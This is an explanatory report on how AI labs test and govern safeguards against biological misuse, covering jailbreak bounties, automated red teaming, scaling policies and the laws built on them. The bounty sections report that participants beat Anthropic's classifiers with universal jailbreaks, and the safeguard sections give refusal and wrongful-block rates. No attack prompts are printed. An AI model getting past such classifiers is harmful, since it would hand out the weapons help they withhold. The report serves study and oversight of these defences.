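Companies have mostly opened their security bounties to the public and kept their jailbreak bounties closed. OpenAI's March 2026 programme excludes jailbreaks and refers interested researchers to private campaigns. Anthropic's public security bounty also excludes jailbreaks, but gives an email address for reporting them. Companies have good reason to be cautious with biology, because a participant who succeeds obtains the information the safeguards are meant to withhold.

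Results are also harder for the public to see when a programme is closed. In July 2026, OpenAI made its biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants sign nondisclosure agreements, so the public relies on OpenAI to report how many people tried and whether anyone won. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because jailbreaks had become harder to find, or because too few skilled people were applying.

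### Outsiders against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published more about its results. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first outside test of classifiers designed mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants received ten forbidden questions and tried to make a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers answer all of them in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on this, by Anthropic's estimate, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype was expensive to run and also refused many harmless requests. A system that blocks almost everything is easy to defend, so the result was weak evidence that a version customers would accept could hold up as well.

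In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demo with eight levels. The challenge drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a method that HackerOne called borderline universal, and the other two each used several jailbreaks.

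Although the classifiers failed, the bounty succeeded, because Anthropic learned of the weakness from people who reported it. The bounty was also cheap, since the prizes came to about 18 cents per chat and nearly all participants were unpaid.

Three months later Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* says the campaign would help the company test the stronger safeguards that its scaling policy might soon require. In January 2026 the company reported that 1,700 hours of red teaming on a newer version had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Security* (2026). These totals do not form a trend, because the questions, the participants and the definition of success changed between tests, and a skilled attacker tests a system far more thoroughly in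 an hour than a curious visitor does.

### The comparison with automated red teaming

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers that matched or exceeded what all its bug bounty participants could do together. It wanted to prepare for attackers more sophisticated than those participants, including large state-backed teams.

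Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company completed the goal on 6 October. It had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The system and the bounty participants worked on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

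*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that human testers in one bounty spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of eight questions, and weaker ones for three others. In some of the 24 pairs, the system may therefore have had only a weak human result to beat. The pairs are also not independent, since a weakness that helps with one question may help with the next.

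The participants tried a wider variety of approaches than the system. Anthropic sorted samples of the attempts into 54 kinds of approach, of which 30 were used by both, 18 only by people and six only by the system, according to 智东西. The approaches found only by people generally scored lower, so the extra variety did not produce the most serious jailbreaks in this comparison. But a weak approach can become a strong one after a company changes its classifiers, and a company that stopped asking people to look for jailbreaks would be slower to find out.

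So far the bounty has served as a measure, and there is no sign that Anthropic has replaced it. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) still lists bug bounties among the company's current protections, though that passage dates from February, before the result. The October update does not announce an end to them. OpenAI has put more money into its own biology bounty.

Even so, an automated system could plausibly replace part of the bounty's work, because it can test each new classifier within two days, and a company preparing a launch cannot wait seven weeks for a bounty to finish. But if Anthropic closed the bounty, it would have no regular way of learning which jailbreaks the system had missed. A smaller bounty that paid only for jailbreaks the system had not found would keep that check, and those jailbreaks are what people still add.

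### Safe harbour and shared reports

Most people who find a fault in a model do not do so as part of a bounty. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments to protect such people. A legal safe harbour would cover research in the public interest if the researchers acted in good faith and followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop companies from closing researchers' accounts. The proposal's most important condition was that companies should not judge good faith "at the sole discretion" of their own staff, as Meta and Anthropic then did. A company with that power could withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

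Companies have a case for keeping some discretion, because someone who wants help with a weapon can claim to be a researcher, and the two may look identical from the chat log alone. An independent reviewer could settle disputes, but would need to see sensitive material and decide quickly.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broader disclosure programmes, and a shared centre that would pass reports to every company affected. Unlike most software faults, which affect one product, a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on its rivals' models. Under separate bounties, the finder has to report the jailbreak several times, and a company without a bounty may never hear of it.

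Companies have acted on parts of this. Anthropic's former disclosure programme, which it merged into its public bounty in 2026, carried HackerOne's standard safe harbour for security research but left the separate field for an AI safe harbour empty. Under the public bounty, Anthropic still reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith, so it has not met the 2024 proposal's main condition. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers some harms that are not security flaws. Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks could become part of a standard report if other developers adopted it.

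### How much the companies copied and what it cost them

The link between Twitter's bounty and the frontier labs is weak. An OpenAI security researcher commented on the Twitter results in 2021, but OpenAI's own bounty two years later excluded the kind of harm that Twitter had paid people to find. Chowdhury's influence is easier to trace, since she later helped organise the 2023 red-teaming exercise at DEF CON.

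OpenAI's biology bounties closely resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. Six months earlier, Anthropic had offered $20,000 and $10,000 for the same two results, and its first test had also used ten questions. OpenAI did not credit Anthropic, but such a specific match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

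OpenAI and Anthropic both had bounties because their 2023 White House commitments included rewarding people who report faults. Anthropic cited those commitments when it announced its 2024 programme. The commitments did not call for universal jailbreaks or a fixed set of questions, so OpenAI probably took that design from Anthropic.

The prizes are trivial sums for companies of this size. Publicly reporting that their safeguards were beaten is a bigger sacrifice, and Anthropic did so in February 2025. The clearest changes in behaviour are to the classifiers, which Anthropic planned to update using bounty reports. No published result from these programmes is known to have delayed a launch. Anthropic also lists the bounty as part of its case that its safeguards work, so dropping it would weaken that case.

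Twitter's bounty ended after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed nearly all of the ethics team within days. The labs' programmes have lasted longer, and OpenAI's move from short campaigns to a permanent programme suggests that it finds them useful. None has yet produced a finding that would delay an important product, so it is unclear whether the labs would keep the programmes if one did.

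Outside confirmation is weak. HackerOne published the figures for the 2025 challenge, but Anthropic was its client. For the 2026 comparison, Anthropic set the goal, built the system, ran the bounties and judged the result. Government testers could check the comparison by running their own attacks on the same eight questions to see whether the automated system had missed anything, since *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes Anthropic giving them direct access to classifier scores.

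## How scaling policies spread, from one company to law

A scaling policy sets out in advance which safeguards a company needs at each level of model capability. This commits the company, at least on paper, to act when a model is dangerous or its safeguards fail, whereas red teaming and bug bounties can only reveal those problems. Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, most of them after governments asked for such policies, and lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have since made rules based on the same idea.

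### How a scaling policy works

The idea came from ARC Evals, a team of outside testers that later became METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five parts of a good policy. The company names the dangerous abilities that its current protections could not handle, describes those protections, and explains how it will test for early signs of danger. It also promises to pause if the abilities appear before better protections are ready, and gives outsiders a way to check that it keeps its commitments. METR argued that people who disagree about the dangers of AI could all accept such a policy, since it stops development only when tests find something dangerous.

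One capability threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was in force from May 2025 to February 2026, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches this threshold, called CBRN-3, when it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

Anthropic tests how close a model is to the threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these tests included trials of whether the model helped novices, evaluations of how well it could automate work on acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions.

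A model that crosses the threshold needs stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic based the scale loosely on American rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Security measures make the model's weights harder to steal, which matters because a thief who had them could remove the other protections. Deployment measures limit misuse by customers. In October 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of deployment measures: controls on who gets access, real-time classifiers, slower and more detailed monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. It first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

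Scaling policies require a company to hold a model back if its safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. When it published the first version, Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean pausing the training of more powerful models. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability.

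METR's proposal made an exception, allowing a company to continue if it considered its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including pressing for regulation. The company had to tell its staff, its board and the government openly that what it was doing was no longer safe.

Tests can come too late if a model improves quickly between them. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, dealt with this by adding a safety margin. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time their effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. (Effective compute combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms.) Passing one of these tests is a warning sign, and Google DeepMind would design them so that a model passed at least one testing interval before it reached the dangerous level. A model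 that did not pass in one round should then not become dangerous before the next.

The wording of a threshold matters as much as the timing of the tests. Anthropic's threshold depends on what counts as significant help, and the company later found that a model could come close to a threshold without anyone being sure it had been crossed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a more precise baseline by comparing the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from 2021 tools. This fixed baseline avoids the shifting comparison that made each GPT-2 release easier to justify than the last.

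### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its proposal. Anthropic said it hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to solve safety problems because doing so would let them build more powerful models. Politicians were already discussing responsible scaling. METR's proposal cites a speech on it by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and a press release from a California state senator.

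In October, ahead of its AI Safety Summit, the British government published 42 recommended practices, some of them on "responsible capability scaling", and asked six leading companies to publish their safety policies. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the companies' responses with these practices. Only Anthropic had a scaling policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy.

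In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which rated each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reports that OpenAI would release only models whose risk was rated medium or below after safeguards, and would stop developing any model whose risk it could not bring below critical. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024, the week before a second summit, in Seoul.

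At the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia signed later, bringing the total to 20.

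In August 2024, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) analysed three policies. The March 2025 edition, published a month after the French summit, covered twelve. The nine new policies came from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

Eight signatories had not done what they promised. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, listed six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. MiniMax appears to have joined days before the deadline, since MLex (2025) reported its name among the additions to the list on 7 February.

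The count has hardly changed since. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written after Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, still counts twelve companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had never promised one, had none either. Signatories that missed the deadline faced no penalty, and little compelled them to publish afterwards.

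### How much the companies copied

Anthropic claimed some of the credit in February 2026, writing that its policy had encouraged others and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Anthropic has an interest in this account, so documents from the companies that followed are better evidence.

Google DeepMind's framework cites the British government's guidance, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI as background, and thanks METR for its expertise. Anthropic's 2023 policy had called for a sixfold safety margin and tests every three months, and Google DeepMind chose the same two figures. The match is too specific to be a coincidence, though METR advised both companies and could have suggested the numbers to each. The framework also thanks Toby Shevlane, whose Oxford thesis had studied the staged release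 of GPT-2, so the company also learned about earlier practices through its staff.

The case that the practice spread to OpenAI is weaker. OpenAI clearly knew of the idea, because that October it explained why it would not use Anthropic's term "Responsible Scaling Policy", saying that better algorithms can make a model much more capable without making it larger (OpenAI, 2023). The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* also finds OpenAI's framework similar in structure to METR's outline. But OpenAI and Microsoft already had a joint board that approved the release of their most capable models, and it had reviewed GPT-4. OpenAI may therefore have been working towards a policy before it saw Anthropic's, and then borrowed the structure.

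The deadline is the simplest explanation for most of the other nine companies. It was a common cause, but it also spread the practice. Governments took the idea from METR and Anthropic and wrote it into a pledge, which brought it to companies that might never have copied a rival.

Features that the pledge did not require help separate borrowing from compliance. METR checked the twelve policies for nine common elements and found that seven policies promised to test models for their full abilities, so that weak tests would not make a model look safe. The Seoul text does not mention this, yet Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft all included it. They probably took it from the earlier policies or from shared advisers, since METR offers companies sample drafts and SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management, helped G42 write its policy.

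Other companies did less than they had promised. The Seoul text called for thresholds, but METR found no capability thresholds in the policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. Nine policies gave conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, while Cohere's gave neither. A framework with no threshold and no condition for halting is closer to imitation than to uptake, by the definitions used for these cases.

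### What the policies promise

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In it, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance (who decides and who checks).

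Anthropic scored highest with 34%. OpenAI scored 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. The researchers therefore also calculated a fairer standard, the peer ceiling, from the best score any company achieved on each criterion.

The table shows the calculation for three imaginary companies and three criteria of equal weight.

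| | Clear thresholds | Outside audit | Risk committee | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 75% | 10% | 0% | 28% |
| Company B | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Company C | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 75% | 90% | 80% |

The last row is the average of the highest scores in each column, which gives a ceiling of (75 + 75 + 90) ÷ 3 = 80%. This is far above Company C's 47% because the companies are good at different things. If Company C had scored highest on all three criteria, the ceiling would also have been 47%.

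For the real policies, the ceilings in the four groups were 47%, 39%, 54% and 75%, averaging 54%. A company with the median score could therefore triple it using only practices that competitors have already put in writing. The 54% average is somewhat too high, because taking the top score on each criterion also picks up any scores that the researchers set too high.

The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Different companies have different parts of a good system. G42 scored 90% for a risk committee of senior managers and 90% for annual outside audits. OpenAI scored 90% for a group that advises its leaders on safety. Anthropic scored 75% for an executive who approves training and release decisions under the policy, and 90% for letting staff report breaches anonymously. Most other companies had little or none of these, and the median score for a risk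 committee was zero.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can take governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI are still being developed. This fits the results for risk analysis, where the ceiling was 39% and the median 17%. For example, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. But a company can set up a committee or hire an auditor without any scientific advance, so technical difficulty can't explain why so few have done it. Executives may be reluctant to give anyone the power to overrule them.

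Vague wording lowered many scores. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" steps as important as a pause, and several measured their risks relative to those of competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

These scores measure what companies promise, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a careless one could score well by writing a detailed policy and ignoring it. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Companies also get credit for having a threshold even if they set it too high to catch anything. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy that came third.

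Assessments that consider conduct can rank companies differently. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on their practices as well as their documents. The experts also put Anthropic and OpenAI first, but placed Google DeepMind above Meta. For safety frameworks alone, the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus.

### What lawmakers took from the policies

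METR had hoped that regulators could build on voluntary policies that had already been tested. After readers worried that people would treat such policies as a substitute for regulation, METR edited its proposal in October 2023 to make clear that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

The European Union used the idea in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the Code or in some other way. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker describes the required "safety and security frameworks" as scaling policies under another name, and the required model reports as "basically system cards".

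The Code is stricter than most of the policies it drew on. Companies that sign must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They must also cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, only Google DeepMind's covered all four. Companies give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but do not have to publish them in full, so a company with no public framework may still have a private one.

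In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI, and appointed a group of experts to propose an alternative. SB 53, signed in September 2025, is narrower and follows that group's report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says the bill takes "a very light-touch approach". Large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework has to explain how the company defines and assesses its capability thresholds, but the company chooses where to set them.

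New York's RAISE Act is similar. It will apply to developers of advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Rules | Start | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | Signatories give the AI Office a framework with measurable risk levels and a report on each model | The European Commission's powers under the AI Act, from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
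| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |

Anthropic and GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, both credit the voluntary policies with shaping these rules. Anthropic is again praising its own influence, but the text of the rules supports the claim. The White House commitments of July 2023 called for testing and reporting. The European and Californian rules also call for written thresholds, the central feature of the company policies that appeared in September 2023.

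The laws also change a policy's value as evidence. Before 2026, a company that broke a published promise risked little beyond embarrassment. In California it can now be fined, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A fine of $1 million is small for a frontier lab, but an official finding that a company broke its own safety rules could do more damage. However, the mere existence of a framework is weaker evidence of a company's intentions now that the law requires one.

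A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary policy, to meet its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive, which suggests the law required less than the leading company had already promised. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

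## Safeguards against biological misuse

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological misuse because it could no longer show that the model was safely below a threshold in its scaling policy. OpenAI and Google announced similar precautions within three months, although both had their own reasons.

### Why Anthropic acted before it was sure

The threshold was CBRN-3, which covers significant help to non-experts with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic judged that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below this threshold to need only ordinary safeguards, but the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company therefore decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted the safeguards ready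 early so it would have time to fix any faults in them.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes tests of Claude Opus 4 that included expert red teaming and virology questions. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of these tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed unlike any model they had tested before. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied stricter safeguards because "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", its name for those safeguards. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4, which the same system card covers, did not come close to the threshold, so it did not apply the stricter safeguards to that model.

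Anthropic called the step precautionary, but its policy largely required it because, as Anthropic explained, stricter safeguards apply unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. A company that required proof of danger before adding safeguards could have released the same model, with the same test results, under its old ones. Anthropic kept the option of removing the new safeguards if later tests showed that the model did not need them.

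### What Anthropic switched on

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, and bounty participants had attacked earlier versions of them. Anthropic described three kinds of use, then generated artificial examples of each to train the classifiers: prohibited, clearly acceptable, and possibly acceptable but close to a dangerous subject. The classifiers check the request and then the answer as the model writes it, and they can block either. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

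Slower, more powerful classifiers search past conversations for misuse that the first classifiers missed. Contractors watch public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions, which Anthropic grants after checking who they are and how they protect their accounts.

Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model's weights. One requires two people to authorise access. Another limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, this gives security staff time to notice a theft. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than a day to copy.

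The policy called for protection "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interpreted this as putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely attacks, and rejected a stricter reading that would require safeguards to work every time. Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It considered this tolerable because it believed that someone without expertise would need a model's help for weeks or months, though it acknowledged that this belief might be wrong. Anthropic had also written the standard, interpreted it and judged its own compliance.

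### What the classifiers cost

The prototype classifiers that Anthropic described in January 2025 added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, they also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic used smaller classifiers in the version it switched on in May, and described the extra computing they needed only as "moderate".

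By January 2026 the extra computing had fallen to about 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The newer system first screens all traffic with a probe, a check that takes very little computing because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. Only suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier, which reads the request and the answer together.

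Anthropic's published figures for an earlier two-stage version show why this saves money. The first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second, and sent about 10% of traffic to it. If the first costs 1 unit per exchange and the second costs 3, the two-stage system costs an average of 1 + (0.10 × 3) = 1.3 units per exchange, less than half the cost of using the second on everything.

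The newer system flagged 0.05% of traffic. At that rate, a million harmless requests would produce about 500 refusals, compared with 3,800 extra refusals at the prototype's rate. But biologists are refused more often than average because they ask about pathogens far more often than other users. In one test before the May 2025 launch, retraining the classifiers to block new jailbreaks raised wrongful blocks on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding more harmless examples to the training data could reduce these wrongful blocks.

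### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had a biological safeguard running before Anthropic's activation. When OpenAI (2025) documented its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, it judged both to be below the "High" threshold in its own scaling policy. It still gave them a monitor that could block answers about biological and chemical threats, citing their "meaningful capability increases". In a simulation, the monitor caught 305 of 309 unsafe conversations from a red-teaming exercise. The simulation did not include attackers changing their approach after being blocked.

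OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) that upcoming models would probably reach the High threshold. It told Axios that its safeguards needed "near perfection" (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025).

On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach" because several small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

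ChatGPT Agent's safeguards also work in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether each answer is safe to show. On deliberately hard examples, the reasoning model flagged 84% of the content it should have blocked, and about 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI accepted some wrongful blocks to miss fewer dangerous answers. In August, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same High classification for the same reason.

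On 1 August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached an alert threshold, which Google sets below the level it considers dangerous. Google had not established whether the model had reached the dangerous level, but said it was taking "a precautionary approach". It added measures to block dangerous answers, monitored use, and limited or disabled abusive accounts.

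That November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) said that later analysis had cleared Deep Think. Google had meanwhile redefined the threshold around how much harm a model would be expected to add in specific scenarios. Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the alert, although it scored higher than Deep Think on some biology tests. Google kept the safeguards anyway. Keeping them probably took little effort once they were built, but a company interested only in appearances could have used the new finding to justify dropping them.

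### Copying or a common cause

All three companies' models were improving at once, which gave them a common reason to add safeguards at about the same time, although the timing also looks like copying. Each company already had a scaling policy with a biological threshold, and they drew on some of the same outside expertise. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, advised Anthropic on likely threats and tested ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI, and Google used SecureBio's virology questions. The best evidence that OpenAI did not simply follow Anthropic's May decision is OpenAI's monitor, which came a month earlier, in April.

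OpenAI may still have borrowed some details. Anthropic published its classifier method in January 2025, three months before OpenAI's monitor appeared. OpenAI's July safeguards also include much the same supporting measures as Anthropic's May safeguards, including a bounty for universal jailbreaks, rapid fixes and exemptions for vetted customers. But OpenAI said its monitor resembled one it already used for image generation, and shared advisers could have recommended the other measures to both companies.

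In February 2026 Anthropic listed other companies' biological classifiers among the successes of its scaling policy, but did not name the companies. Anthropic's influence on OpenAI and Google probably came more from the earlier spread of scaling policies than from the activation. NTI's *Risky Business* has since recommended that other developers follow OpenAI in classifying a model as high-risk before they have definitive evidence.

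### How each practice supported the next

Anthropic's safeguards are also an example of reinforcement between practices.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The scaling policy set a deadline | The policy required stricter safeguards for any model not clearly below the threshold | Documented |
| The deadline produced the classifiers | Anthropic planned classifiers for these safeguards in October 2024 and later credited the policy | Partly inferred, because the causal claim is Anthropic's own |
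| Outsiders tested the classifiers | Bounty participants attacked several versions, and HackerOne published figures for one challenge | Documented |
| Testing improved the classifiers | Anthropic described weaknesses that testing had revealed and redesigned the system to address them | Documented by Anthropic |
| Anthropic published the results | The system card covers the model's abilities, and a separate report covers attacks on the safeguards | Documented |
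| Publication led other companies to act | Similar safeguards followed, but OpenAI had begun earlier | Inferred |

The deadline fell whenever Anthropic was ready to release a sufficiently capable model. Anthropic wrote that the policy, by making safeguards a launch requirement, helped a growing organisation work on them faster. This is plausible, because the classifiers cost money and inconvenienced some customers. But Anthropic might have built them anyway, and no public record shows that it had to delay Claude Opus 4 for them.

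The link between the policy and outside testing is stronger. Anthropic counts its bug bounty towards four of the seven requirements in its standard for these safeguards. Reports from testers can also improve the classifiers quickly. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of a red-teaming exercise. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, although deploying one could take days.

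Anthropic found its May 2025 safeguards report useful both internally and for explaining risks to the public. This led it to promise in February 2026 to publish broader Risk Reports every three to six months.

### What the tests leave uncertain

The case for these safeguards depends on how dangerous the models would be without them, which tests have not established. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It said it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but that the results did not show the risk was high either. Written tests measure knowledge, but making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. In OpenAI's tests, even the much older GPT-4o scored above the human average on a set of virology questions.

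OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT Agent helped people who had scientific training but no background in biology. They took written quizzes about two biological agents, with and without the model. Average scores were 51% with it and 45% without it on one quiz, and 37% and 38% on the other. The study was designed to detect only a large effect. Participants used a version with safeguards, so the results do not show how much help an unprotected model would give. Experts who tried an unprotected version thought that it could substantially help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skills.

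Laboratory trials come closer to measuring real danger, but they are slow. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial comparing novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Google DeepMind considered the preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, although the trial had used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic also supported a laboratory trial and called the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

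It is fair to object that these safeguards burden biologists to prevent a danger nobody has demonstrated. The companies answer that waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack. Falling costs strengthen their case, since a safeguard that adds 1% to computing costs is a reasonable precaution even against an unlikely catastrophe. But uncertainty makes it harder to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it convince governments and other companies to act, but later conceded that its own doubts made its case weak.

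Outsiders also have trouble checking the security measures that stop thieves from removing the classifiers. *ChatGPT Agent*, an online review of OpenAI's safeguards, complained that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own security standard for High models. The reviewer considered the standard so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that OpenAI had met it.

### Unprotected models and the position in late 2026

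Classifiers of this kind work only while a company controls the computers that run its model, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. Developers of open-weight models have to rely on measures that shape the model itself, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, and users may be able to undo some of these by training the model further.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai release open-weight models, and in June 2026 none had a published safety framework. They may have taken precautions privately, but they had made no public commitment to add biological safeguards at a particular threshold. OpenAI had warned a year earlier that "not all organizations will take the same precautions".

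This limits what the leading companies can achieve alone, because someone seeking help with a weapon can choose the least protected model that is good enough. If an unprotected model matched Claude Opus 4 a year after Opus 4's release, the safeguards on Opus 4 would have delayed that help by about a year. The delay could still be valuable if governments used it to improve disease surveillance or the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

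Anthropic and OpenAI were still running bounties on their biological safeguards in the second half of 2026. California's SB 53 now gives companies another reason to keep such safeguards if they have promised them in their published frameworks.

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. OpenAI now sponsors access for trusted developers working on defences such as the early detection of outbreaks. Vetted access can spare legitimate researchers many wrongful refusals, but safety then depends partly on how well the company chooses its customers and how well they protect their accounts.

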